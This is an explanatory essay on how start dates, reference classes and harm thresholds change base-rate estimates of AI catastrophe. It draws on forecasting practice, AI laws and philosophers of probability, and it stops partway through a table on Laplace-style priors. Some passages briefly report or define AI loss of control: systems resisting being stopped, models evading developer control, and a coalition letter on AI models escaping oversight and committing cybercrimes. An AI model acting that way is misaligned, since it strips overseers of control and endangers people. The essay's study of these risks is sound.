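# How start dates and reference classes change base rates for AI catastrophe

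## What a base rate of catastrophe is and which choices go into it

A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a set of past cases, used as the starting point for a forecast. Some forecasters have tried to find a base rate for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence, where a catastrophe is an event above a stated threshold of deaths or damage. No AI system has yet caused such an event, so they have to use other kinds of cases, such as wars, epidemics, industrial accidents or earlier technologies. Their choices of which cases to include and what year to start counting from can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred or more.

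A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a forecasting course, estimates the chance, as of November 2021, that Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. But Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding the five terms that had ended before that point gives 49 of 53, or 92%. Biden was also 78, and at the death rate in the actuarial tables, about 5.1% a year, his chance of surviving the rest of the term was around 85%. All three methods are reasonable, and here they happen to give similar results.

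A careless forecaster can also define a reference class in a way that assumes the answer. The same chapter describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its writer put Trump in a class of candidates who were good with the media but could never be president, noted that nobody in that class had ever won, and raised the resulting 0% a little because of Trump's strong polls. The chapter recommends using the simplest class available or averaging over many ways of building one.

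### From a count to a probability

Four disasters in a decade and four in a millennium are very different records, so a count needs something to divide it by. That something is exposure: the amount of time, or the number of cases, in which the event could have happened. The rate is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, and the simplest estimate of it is

rate = events ÷ exposure.

A rate is not yet a probability. To get the chance of at least one event in the next t years, cut those years into n short slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about rate × t ÷ n, so the chance of getting through all of them without an event is (1 − rate × t ÷ n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get thinner, that product approaches exp(−rate × t), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. What remains is the chance of at least one event:

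probability over t years = 1 − exp(−rate × t).

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant over the period and that one event doesn't change the chance of another. Real disasters can break both assumptions. For instance, one war may lead to another, or frighten governments into preventing the next.

To see how much the choices matter, suppose a chronicle covers 1,000 years and records four events with death tolls above some threshold. The first is an epidemic in the early centuries. The other three are a second epidemic, a war and a chemical plant explosion, all in the last 100 years.

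Over the full window the rate is 4 ÷ 1,000, or 0.4% a year, and the chance of at least one event in a decade is 1 − exp(−0.04), about 4%. If the start date, the point from which counting begins, moves to 100 years ago, the rate becomes 3 ÷ 100, or 3% a year, and the chance per decade becomes 1 − exp(−0.3), about 26%. The ratio between the two chances shrinks over longer forecasts because no probability can exceed 100%. Over a century, the two start dates give 33% and 95%, less than a threefold difference.

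Either start date is defensible. If the world changed a century ago and a different process now produces the disasters, including the first 900 years makes the estimate too low. If nothing changed, the last century was unlucky, and the longer record gives a better estimate because it covers more years. It is hard to tell which is true from three events. If one of them had happened a few years earlier, just outside the shorter window, the recent rate would have been 2% a year instead of 3%.

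The second choice is which events to count. A forecaster who cares about one cause would count only the events with that cause, which changes the estimates again.

| Events counted | Start 1,000 years ago | Start 100 years ago |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.4% a year, 4% per decade | 3% a year, 26% per decade |
| Epidemics | 0.2% a year, 2% per decade | 1% a year, 10% per decade |
| Chemical-plant explosions | 0.1% a year, 1% per decade | 1% a year, 10% per decade |
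| AI disasters | 0 | 0 |

The choice of reference class partly determines the start date. In the row for chemical plants, suppose the industry is only 50 years old. No plant could have exploded in the 950 years before that, so those years don't count as exposure. The rate should then be 1 ÷ 50, or 2% a year, which is 18% per decade.

Calendar years may not be the right unit of exposure. Say there were 20 plants for the first 25 years and 180 for the next 25. Together they have run for 5,000 plant-years with one explosion. For 180 plants running today, that implies a rate of 3.6% a year, or a 30% chance of at least one explosion in a decade. The same single explosion has now given estimates from 1% to 30%. For AI, the unit could be a calendar year, a newly trained model or a doubling of the computing power used in training.

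### How many deaths make a catastrophe

A forecaster must first decide how bad an event has to be to count as a catastrophe, and there is no agreed threshold. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could end humanity, "global catastrophic risk" has no single crisp definition. "Existential risk" does, and the review takes it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a threat of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The second part of that definition includes irrecoverable collapse and some kinds of lasting dystopia. These are awkward to count because they need not involve any particular number of deaths. Most forecasting questions instead set a minimum number of deaths.

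The highest threshold for catastrophe is human extinction. It was one of two main thresholds in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For the questions on AI, extinction meant a human population below 5,000. The other threshold was the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, explained in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The choice of threshold considerably affects the estimate. Superforecasters put the chance by 2100, from any cause, at 9% for the lower threshold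 and 1% for extinction.

Ten percent of humanity is now more than 800 million people. *Improving judgments of existential risk* describes an imagined great-power war that kills 600 million, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War, and even that war would fall short of the 10% threshold today. The Second World War killed between 2% and 3% of the people then alive, so it would count under a 1% threshold but not under a 10% one. The tournament also used a 1% threshold, in a question that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes, which asked whether a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humans within five years. Allowing a decade instead of five years would also count slower disasters, such as a long famine.

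Legislators have set far lower thresholds. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, concerns the risk that a developer's most advanced models will "materially contribute" to a single incident that causes either "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. An incident could therefore meet the threshold without killing anyone. The quoted wording comes from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws.

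The threshold could have been a number other than 50. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version of the bill that set it at 100 people. New York adopted California's figures in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has not become law, also uses them.

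European rules cover less severe harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the European Union's approach also includes infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, even a single death can qualify as a "serious incident" for incident reports under the Code.

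A low threshold provides more data, because accidents and attacks that kill 50 people are common enough to count, while events that kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, are extremely rare or absent, depending on how far back one looks. But the smaller events are less closely linked to the outcome people fear. A death toll of 800 million is 16 million times a death toll of 50, so estimating the chance of the larger event from the smaller ones requires an assumption about how quickly events become rarer as death tolls rise.

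If each tenfold increase in deaths halves the frequency of events, those at the top of the range would be about 150 times rarer than those at the bottom. If each tenfold increase instead cuts the frequency to a tenth, they would be 16 million times rarer. The same count of small disasters can therefore give estimates for the largest ones that differ by a factor of about a hundred thousand. It is also unclear whether one rate of decline holds across the whole range, because whatever limits an explosion to one factory does not limit a pathogen that spreads from person to person.

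The effect of a start date also depends on whether the threshold is a number of deaths or a share of humanity. In 1300 the world had roughly 400 million people, so an event that killed 40 million would have reached a 10% threshold. The same toll today would be about 0.5% of the population. Because the population has grown, a threshold based on the number of deaths makes the recent past look more dangerous than a threshold based on share does.

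### What makes a catastrophe "AI-driven"

An AI system could be involved in a disaster in several ways. Someone could use it to do harm, for example to design a pathogen (misuse). It could fail at its intended task, as when faulty software shuts down a power grid (accident). Or it could act against the wishes of the people responsible for it and resist their attempts to stop it (loss of control). Each type calls for a different set of past cases. The natural reference class for misuse is past attacks by terrorists and states, and for accidents it is industrial and software failures. Loss of control has no obvious reference class of large disasters.

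Published definitions mix these meanings. In a later project that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, the researchers defined a cluster of bad outcomes. It included AI-caused extinction and any case in which an AI system, "either through misuse or misalignment", caused the human population to fall by 50% or more and wellbeing to drop by a large amount. (Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend.) A probability for that cluster cannot be compared directly with one for loss of control alone.

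California's statute covers less than its opening findings suggest. The findings name both malicious uses and malfunctions as concerns, but the operative definition requires the model to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. If a model gave a plant operator a wrong instruction by mistake and 60 people died as a result, most people would call that an AI accident, yet it seems to meet none of the three conditions.

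The definition in AGORA's copy also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would remove many military uses. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so exposure under the statute begins with the first such model and amounts to a few years at most.

A base rate also depends on how large a part AI must play for a catastrophe to count as an AI catastrophe. In the imagined war from *Improving judgments of existential risk*, automated weapons amplify biological and nuclear fighting. Forecasters might disagree about whether to count the 600 million deaths under war or AI. An epidemic that someone engineered with a chatbot's help could likewise be counted under biological risk or AI risk, and anyone who adds separate estimates for the two may count it twice.

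A definition of catastrophe with a low enough threshold of harm already includes some cases of AI models evading control. In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the leaders of the US Senate about recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes. The letter comes from advocates, so it is no substitute for a catalogue of such incidents.

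### When the count is zero

No AI system has killed 10% of humanity, or even 1%, so the count of catastrophes at these thresholds is zero. Dividing that count by exposure gives a base rate of zero, whether the counting starts in 1956, when researchers gave the field its name, or in late 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Taken literally, that rate would mean an AI catastrophe is impossible, which hardly anyone believes.

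The start date still matters, because 70 years without a catastrophe would be much better evidence of safety than four if the early years carried any danger. Mostly they did not, since a program that played checkers in the 1960s had no way to kill 10% of humanity. Counting those years as evidence that AI is safe is like counting the centuries before the first chemical plant as evidence that chemical plants are safe.

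When a reference class contains no catastrophes, a forecaster can still get an estimate above zero by starting with a prior, a probability held before looking at the record. The rule of thumb in *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, for instance, gives an event that has never happened some chance of happening next time. The forecaster can also widen the reference class until it contains some catastrophes, but it will then include cases that have little to do with AI.

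Forecasters call a prediction based on the record of similar cases an outside view. An inside view starts from the details of the case itself, such as what current AI systems can do, how their developers test them and who has access to them. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that people in the tournament disagreed about AI mostly because some took the outside view and others the inside view.

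## How philosophers choose among reference classes

In 1866 the English logician John Venn asked how an insurer should estimate a man's chance of survival. In his example, eight in ten men aged fifty live another eleven years, so John Smith, who is fifty, seems to have an 80% chance of reaching 61. But if Smith also has tuberculosis, he belongs to a second class, whose members are less likely to live that long. Venn pointed out that every person has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and that logic alone does not determine which one to use.

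Venn thought the problem had a mild form and an aggravated one. In the mild form, the classes are nested, as when Smith is an animal, a man and an Englishman. Perhaps 99 in 100 animals die within a year, but most animals are so unlike Smith that his insurer can't use the figure. A narrower class is better, until it holds too few people to give a stable average. Venn advised widening the class as long as the benefit of including more people outweighs the loss of similarity to Smith.

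In the aggravated form of the problem, the classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and helps nine in ten consumptives. These figures don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go, because both could be true whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen died there or nearly all recovered. Venn would have guessed that a man's lungs matter more to his health than his birthplace, but that guess comes from medicine rather than the two statistics.

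Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher who named the reference class problem, turned the advice about nested classes into a rule: use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Franklin's *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, 2010). According to Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, Reichenbach held that a forecaster faced with overlapping classes should draw no conclusion and should collect figures for the overlap. An insurer can collect such figures, but nobody can do so for AI catastrophes.

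In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek raised several objections to the rule. It has no cutoff for how many cases make statistics "reliable". A hundred may be plenty for estimating how often men of fifty die but far too few for estimating how often lightning kills them. Two classes can also be equally narrow but have different frequencies. And many pairs of classes cannot be ranked by narrowness because neither contains the other, as with Englishmen and people with tuberculosis.

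### Does the problem go away if probability is only a degree of belief?

Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects most interpretations of probability, not just the frequency interpretation. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible outcomes, so it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical interpretation, it measures how far some evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence one includes. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a certain kind of setup to produce a certain result, so it depends on how one classifies the setup, and any real setup is of many kinds.

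In the subjective interpretation, a probability is a person's degree of belief. One version requires these beliefs to match observed frequencies, so the person still has to choose a reference class in which to measure them. Another requires only that the beliefs be consistent with one another. This avoids the reference class problem but leaves it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions, which is why Hájek called such accounts "no-theory" theories.

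Devanesan (2023) argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that a doctor who reports a credence, or degree of belief, about one patient still has to decide which objective considerations should shape it. The argument is relevant to AI because a forecaster may say that a figure for catastrophe is only a credence and so needs no reference class.

Hájek divided the reference class problem into a metaphysical problem and an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is that John Smith seems to have several different probabilities of dying this year, when he should have only one. Hájek's answer is that probability is always relative to a condition. Smith has one chance of dying given that he is thirty, another given that he lives in India and another given that he has cancer. In one of Venn's examples these are 2%, 10% and 80%. They don't conflict, because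 each is conditional on a different fact. The epistemological problem is which of them an insurer should rely on when deciding what to charge Smith, and Hájek conceded that his answer does not solve it. A forecaster with several conditional probabilities of an AI catastrophe also has to decide which to rely on.

### A start date is a reference class

Next year belongs to three reference classes: "years since 1500", "years since 1956" and "years since 2022". They are nested, since each class contains the ones that start later. So choosing a start date is a case of Venn's mild form, and Reichenbach's rule applies to it directly.

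Under the rule, a forecaster should prefer the latest start date. The years since ChatGPT's release resemble next year in more ways than the years since 1956 do, and last year resembles it more closely still. But the rule also requires reliable statistics, which short windows don't provide. If the chance of a catastrophe were 50% a year, four years would still pass without one 1 time in 16. If the annual chance were constant and above about 4%, seventy years without a catastrophe would have a probability of less than 5%.

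A longer record makes the base rate more precise, but it does so by adding years that are less and less like the one in question, back to the harmless checkers programs of the 1960s. Reichenbach's rule includes both similarity and precision but doesn't specify how to weigh them. Statisticians have methods for weighting old data against new, but these require assumptions about how quickly the world changes.

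Venn explained why such changes are hard to detect. He wrote that the proportion of heads in coin tosses stays stable however long one keeps tossing, while death rates and other natural regularities eventually drift. A few cases show no pattern, a considerable number will show one, and it takes a very great number to establish that the pattern is changing.

Reference classes with different start dates are sure to be nested only if they are otherwise the same. Suppose one forecaster compares AI with general-purpose technologies since 1500 and another compares it with technologies of every kind since 1956. AI belongs to both classes, but neither class contains the other. This is the aggravated form of the reference class problem, where Reichenbach's rule doesn't apply.

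Hájek added that the order of the cases matters as well as their selection. For Reichenbach, a probability was the value that a frequency approaches in an endless sequence, and reordering the sequence can change that value. If heads and tails alternate forever, the frequency of heads approaches one half. Because there are infinitely many of each, the same tosses can be rearranged so that two heads come before each tail, and the frequency then approaches two thirds. Reichenbach devoted a chapter of his theory to the order of probability sequences.

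Reordering a finite record doesn't change its total count, but it can change which cases a start date keeps, because a start date keeps only the end of the list. The last hundred AI models by release date will include many small, cheap ones, while the last hundred by computing power used in training will be the largest ones. Either group could be called the hundred most advanced models, but the number of serious failures could differ a good deal between them.

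### When a narrow class should replace a broad one

If a forecaster keeps narrowing the reference class under Reichenbach's rule and ignores the requirement for reliable statistics, they end up with a class that has one member, such as next year. The frequency of catastrophe in that class is either 0% or 100%, and nobody yet knows which. The philosopher Henry Kyburg was the first to describe this difficulty, as Thorn relates in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, and he proposed a remedy that defines "reliable" more precisely.

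Kyburg stated every frequency as a range. Under his rule, a narrow class does not replace a broad one if the broad class's range fits inside the narrow one's. Suppose 25% of Californians have a university degree, and we know only that the figure for southern Californians is between 10% and 40%. Since 25% falls inside that range, it remains the best estimate for someone from San Diego.

The imaginary chronicle of four disasters in 1,000 years, three of them in the last 100, shows how the rule works. The ranges here are 95% confidence intervals, which cover roughly the rates at which the observed count would be unsurprising. The full record gives 0.1% to 1.0% a year, and the last century gives 0.6% to 8.8%. The full record's range doesn't fit inside the last century's, so the forecaster uses only the last century. If only one of the four disasters had fallen in the last century, that century's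 range would have been 0.03% to 5.6%. The full record's range would have fitted inside it, and the forecaster would have kept all 1,000 years.

A four-year window with no disasters is compatible with any rate from zero to about nine disasters per decade. Under Kyburg's rule, such a window could hardly ever replace a longer record, so a forecaster would keep using the old rate even if the world had changed in 2022.

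Thorn gives an example in which Kyburg's rule leads to the wrong answer. A company makes urns, and 51% of all the balls in its urns are red. One particular ball is in an urn of 100, and an inspector who can tell only whether a ball is white finds exactly 49 white ones. Between 0% and 51% of the balls in that urn are therefore red. Because this range includes the company-wide 51%, Kyburg's rule keeps 51% as the chance that the ball is red, even though the inspection can only have lowered that chance. A forecaster would make the same mistake by keeping the long-run rate of deadly epidemics after learning that smallpox no longer exists, on the grounds that the new rate might be just as high.

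Thorn's stricter alternative lets a forecaster use a broad class only if everything they know about the narrow class would also hold for an arbitrary part of the broad class as large as the narrow one. This resolves the urn case, because the inspector's count is special knowledge. It also rules out most long records for AI, because everyone who asks the question knows something unusual about the years since 2022 that bears on the risk. The test shows that the long-run rate needs adjusting, but not by how much.

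Another of Thorn's examples, adapted from the philosopher John Pollock, bears even more directly on start dates. At least 90% of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, so at least 9 in 11 members of the class "birds or sea tortoises" can fly. Using this class would give Herman, a sea tortoise, at least a 9 in 11 chance of being able to fly. The statistics are correct, but the inference is absurd because all the information in them is about birds. Thorn rules it out by adding the condition that the forecaster must not know too much about the part of the class that excludes the case in question.

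For an AI catastrophe, "years since 1500" is the same kind of class, because almost all the information in it is about years before AI existed. So the objection to an early start date is more basic than a concern about slightly outdated data.

The objection is weaker for a broader event, such as the death of a tenth of humanity from any cause, because wars and epidemics were possible in 1500. The same start date can therefore be reasonable for one event and misleading for another.

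### Combining classes that overlap

Franklin illustrates the aggravated form of the reference class problem by asking how likely Jones, a Texan philosopher, is to be a millionaire. In the example, 99% of Texans are millionaires and 1% of philosophers are, and there are no figures for Texan philosophers. Franklin calls the problem unsolved and thinks any combination of such conflicting figures is unreliable, though others have proposed formulas for combining them.

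Kyburg and his co-author Choh Man Teng recommended the interval between the two frequencies, so Jones's chance of being a millionaire is somewhere from 1% to 99%. It is a cautious answer, and here an almost empty one. Thorn argues that a single number is often possible. Imagine pairing every member of one class with every member of the other, and keep only the pairs in which both people have the property or both lack it. If the frequencies in the two classes are a and b, a share a × b of all pairs have the property twice, and a share (1 − a) × (1 − b) lack it twice. Among the pairs that remain, the frequency of the property is

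a × b ÷ [a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)].

Jones is in both classes, so he can be paired with himself, and that pair is certain to be kept. The class of pairs is also more specific than either original class. Thorn therefore argues that anyone who accepts Reichenbach's preference for specific classes should use the class of pairs. For Jones, the formula gives 50%. Thorn's own example is Robert, who lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. Among residents of south-facing apartments, 60% own cars, and among third-floor residents, 40% do. The formula gives 50% for Robert too.

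When both frequencies are above 50%, the result is higher than either. For example, 60% and 70% give 78%. Thorn finds this plausible because two signs that point the same way should count for more than one. By the same arithmetic, two frequencies below 50% give a result lower than either, which matters a great deal for rare events.

Pollock's formula needs a third number, the frequency of the property among all cases. The formula is easiest to follow in odds, where a chance of 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1 to 4. It multiplies the odds in the two classes, then divides by the overall odds. If the overall frequency is 50%, Pollock's answer is the same as Thorn's. Otherwise the two can differ greatly, as the table shows for an overall frequency of 0.1%.

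| Frequencies in the two classes | Kyburg and Teng | Thorn | Pollock, with 0.1% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 40% to 60% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 60% and 70% | 60% to 70% | 78% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% and 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1% and 10% | 1% to 10% | 0.1% | 53% |

Suppose a new technology belongs to two classes, and 1% of the technologies in each have caused a catastrophe. The first method gives the new technology a 1% chance of causing one. Thorn's formula gives 0.01%, because it treats 50% as neutral and therefore counts membership in each class as strong evidence of safety. Pollock's formula compares each class with technologies in general. If only one technology in a thousand causes a catastrophe, each class is about ten times as dangerous as usual, and belonging to both raises the chance to 9%.

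Pollock's reading seems more sensible for catastrophes, but Thorn objects that almost any property is rare among all objects. If 1% of everything has some property, and half the members of each of two classes have it, Pollock's formula estimates that 99% of the things in both classes have it. A forecaster can avoid this by replacing "everything" with "all technologies", but that means choosing another reference class, and the answer depends heavily on that choice.

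Multiplying odds also treats the two classes as independent evidence, but proposed classes for AI tend to share members. For example, nuclear weapons could be listed both as a dangerous technology and as a cause of arms races, and multiplying the odds would then count the same history twice.

A referee of Thorn's paper found a related weakness. If pairs are replaced with groups of three, with one member from the first class and two from the second, frequencies of 75% and 25% give an answer of 25% instead of 50%. Thorn replies that an even more specific class restores the original answer, but the regrouping can be repeated with larger groups, and stopping this requires a limit on group size. Thorn finds such a limit plausible but admits knowing of no direct and compelling argument for it.

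### Testing which features matter

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that a forecaster should use the broadest homogeneous class, meaning the broadest one in which no relevant division changes the frequency. A class that mixes smokers and non-smokers should be divided if the two groups die at different rates. Dividing people by whether they were born on an odd or even date would just leave less data for each group if their death rates are the same.

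Thorn notes that, in practice, the rule often leads to the same class as Reichenbach's, because a narrower class with a different frequency shows that the broader one wasn't homogeneous. For start dates, the rule shifts the burden of proof, because the forecaster begins with the whole record and drops the early years only after finding that their rate was different.

Salmon's rule is hard to apply to a short record, because almost any division of it produces some difference. The imaginary chronicle has one disaster in its first 500 years and three in the next 500, which could be a real change or chance. Homogeneity is a property of the underlying process, and four events provide little evidence about that process. The rule also has a technical limit, because Salmon defined reference classes as infinite sequences of events ordered in time, and Thorn sees no obvious way to extend the account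 to populations without such an order. Without that extension, the account would exclude many comparisons between AI and a set of other technologies.

Courts also have to choose reference classes, and the law professor Edward Cheng has proposed that they borrow a method from statistics. Cheng's 2009 paper, *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, gives the example of a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, and the defendant's lawyers point out that she smokes. Cheng treats each class as a statistical model. A class that is too narrow fits accidents of the data that won't recur, like a wiggly curve drawn through every data point, and one that is too broad misses real patterns, like a straight line drawn through curved data.

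Statisticians have scores for balancing these two errors. One that Franklin discusses in reply to Cheng is the Akaike information criterion:

score = 2 × (number of fitted quantities) − 2 × ln(likelihood).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the likelihood is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data. A lower score is better. Adding detail to a model can only raise the likelihood, but each quantity estimated from the data adds two points to the score.

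Suppose there are 100 chemical plants on the coast and 100 inland, and that eight of the coastal plants and two of the inland ones have exploded. Treating all 200 as one class means estimating a single frequency, 5%, and gives an Akaike information criterion (AIC) score of 81.4. Splitting them means estimating two frequencies, 8% and 2%, and gives a score of 79.4. Lower scores are better, so the classes should be split and the estimate for a coastal plant should be 8%. But if seven coastal plants and three inland ones had exploded, the split would score 81.7 and the single class, still at 81.4, would be the better choice.

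If there have been no explosions, the single class and the split both fit the record perfectly. The single class scores 2 and the split scores 4, so the criterion favors the single class however different the two kinds of plant may be. In a record without catastrophes, it would likewise favor grouping recent AI models with older software, only because there are no events to distinguish them.

Cheng claims only to rank the classes that the parties propose, because no one knows how to find the single best one. That may be enough for a judge, who has to decide between two sides, but a forecaster has no opponent to propose other classes and may never think of the best one.

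Franklin accepts that the Akaike criterion often predicts well but doubts that counting fitted parameters is the right way to measure simplicity. Some methods draw a smooth curve by averaging nearby points, and they predict about as well without having few parameters. The equivalent for start dates would be to give older years gradually less weight instead of excluding them.

Franklin proposes that the ideal reference class contains everything that shares all the relevant features of the case. A feature is relevant if it correlates with the outcome and adds information that the other features don't. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had carried through New York's Kennedy airport on seven earlier, undetected trips. The court based its estimate on other Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. It could ignore Shonubi's job as a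 toll collector because there was no reason to think that toll collectors carry unusual amounts of heroin. The period was one of the relevant features, so a start date can be tested for relevance in the same way.

The method works when the ideal class contains enough cases, but if that class is empty, the forecaster faces the same problem as in the Texan philosopher example. For AI, it is also hard to establish which features are relevant. Measuring how a feature correlates with catastrophe requires cases with and without the feature, including some that ended in catastrophe and some that didn't. No technology before AI could form its own plans, so the record of earlier technologies can't show how strongly that ability correlates with mass death.

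The alternative is to use prior knowledge of what causes what. Franklin considers this legitimate as long as experts or opposing lawyers can challenge it, because people tend to give too much weight to very rare disasters such as air crashes. The claim that AI is so new that only the last four years count deserves that kind of challenge, as does the claim that AI is one more technology in a series going back centuries.

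### One forecast or many

The methods so far try to choose a class for one prediction. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, show that the problem becomes much easier when someone makes many predictions. Suppose two hospital models estimate each patient's chance of returning within 12 weeks. Both models' estimates are right on average for men, for women and for every other group anyone has checked, yet the models often disagree about individual patients. The hospital seems to have to choose between them arbitrarily.

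Roth and Tolbert use the disagreement itself as a reference class. Collect the patients for whom the first model's estimate is clearly higher. Say that there are 1,000 of them and that the models' average estimates are 30% and 10%. Then count how many came back. If 290 did, the second model is badly wrong about this group. If 200 did, both are wrong. No count could be close to both 300 and 100, so at least one model fails the test. (If the larger group is the one where the second model's estimates are higher, the same test works there.)

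The hospital corrects the failing model for that group, which lowers its average squared error, and then looks for another group on which the models disagree. Because that error can't fall below zero, the process has to end, leaving two models that agree on nearly every patient. Roth and Tolbert give an example in which the models start out reasonably accurate. Bringing them within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 34,000 data points.

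This doesn't help with a single forecast. If one forecaster gives a 3% chance of catastrophe next year and another gives 0.4%, both expect a year without one. A catastrophe would favor the 3% forecast without refuting the other, since events with a 0.4% probability sometimes happen.

Human extinction caused by AI is clearly a single case in this sense, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity could in principle happen more than once, but people could hardly observe enough of them to test anyone's method. With a threshold of 50 deaths, AI disasters might eventually become common enough, after many people had died, for forecasts to correct each other in the way Roth and Tolbert describe.

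A forecaster could try to get around this by testing methods instead of individual forecasts. One method might always count from the most recent major change in a technology, and another might always use the longest record available. Both could be applied to accidents in aviation, mining, medicine and hundreds of other fields, where the outcomes are known. The results would be better evidence about start dates than intuition is.

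It would take a lot of data, however. Models that agree to within 5 percentage points would not help here, because 0.4% and 3% are already that close. In the bound that Roth and Tolbert use for their example, the number of data points needed is proportional to 1 ÷ tolerance^3.5. Tightening the tolerance from 5 points to 1 would therefore take about 280 times as many data points, or more than nine million, if the other settings stayed the same. Models of rare events can start with smaller errors, which reduces the number somewhat, but there are nowhere near that many independent industrial histories.

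Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome, as Venn noticed in his Madeira example. If an insurer charged Englishmen a high premium and consumptives a low one, consumptive Englishmen would all sign up as consumptives, and both sets of statistics would stop being accurate. Venn called such forecasts "suicidal" prophecies. A high published estimate of AI risk might lead governments to restrict AI, and a low one might lead companies to take less care, so a later tally of outcomes would partly reflect people's reactions to the forecasts.

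Suppose a large, clean test found that short windows predicted accidents better in 300 industries. A forecaster who then used a short window for AI would still need to argue that AI resembles those industries in how its risks change over time. Assuming that resemblance is also a choice of reference class, and AI catastrophe would be a single case within that class.

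## Estimating the rate of something that has never happened

When the count of past catastrophes is zero, a forecaster needs a prior to get an estimate above zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied one when he asked how likely the sun would be to rise tomorrow if all we knew about it was that it had risen on each of the last n days. His answer, now called the rule of succession, is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The chance that the sun doesn't rise is then 1 ÷ (n + 2), which shrinks as the record gets longer but never reaches zero.

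The rule follows from a uniform prior, which treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, derives it with billiard balls, and the same argument works for catastrophes. One ball rolls onto a table one metre wide, and its distance from the left edge, in metres, represents the unknown chance of a catastrophe in any one year. Another ball then rolls for each year, and each one that stops to the left of the first counts as a catastrophe.

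If n years pass without a catastrophe, the first ball is the leftmost of n + 1 balls. Every ball is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance of this is 1 ÷ (n + 1). For another k years to pass without one, the first ball has to be the leftmost of n + k + 1 balls, which has a chance of 1 ÷ (n + k + 1). Dividing the second chance by the first gives (n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 1), the chance that a clean record of n years lasts k years more. The chance of at least one catastrophe in those k years is the remainder:

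k ÷ (n + k + 1).

Laplace also had to choose a start date. According to the philosopher Norton, he put the beginning of history 5,000 years ago, or about 1.8 million sunrises, and expressed the result as a bet that the sun would rise again.

At the end of 2026, about 70 years have passed since researchers named the field of AI, 14 since neural networks became the leading method for image recognition, and 4 since ChatGPT's release. For the next ten years, Laplace's rule gives a chance of catastrophe of 10 ÷ 81, or 12%, if the count starts in 1956. Starting in 2012 gives 10 ÷ 25, or 40%, and starting in 2022 gives 10 ÷ 15, or 67%.

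The formula ignores the number of deaths, so it gives 67% both for an AI disaster that kills at least 1% of humanity and for one that kills everybody. The second can't be as likely as the first unless every disaster that kills at least 1% kills everybody. The formula would also give 67% for a catastrophe caused by any other product launched in 2022. The problem begins in the first year, when there is no record at all and the rule gives a 50% chance of a catastrophe within a year and 91% within ten.

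### A prior that expects a long wait

A beta prior keeps the same arithmetic but lets the forecaster choose the starting probability. It works as if the forecaster had seen some imaginary years before the record began. Laplace's rule amounts to two such years, one with a catastrophe and one without. If there are X imaginary years instead, and only one has a catastrophe, then the first-trial probability, which is the chance of the event before any record exists, is 1 ÷ X. After n real years without a catastrophe, the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (X + n).

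Take X = 300 and a start date of 2022. The chance of getting through the next year is 303 ÷ 304, the chance of getting through the year after that is 304 ÷ 305, and the tenth fraction is 312 ÷ 313. Multiplying all ten cancels everything except 303 ÷ 313, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10 ÷ 313, or 3.2%. The general formula is

k ÷ (X − 1 + n + k).

| First-trial probability | Start 1956 | Start 2012 | Start 2022 |
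|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% | 67% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 14% | 16% |
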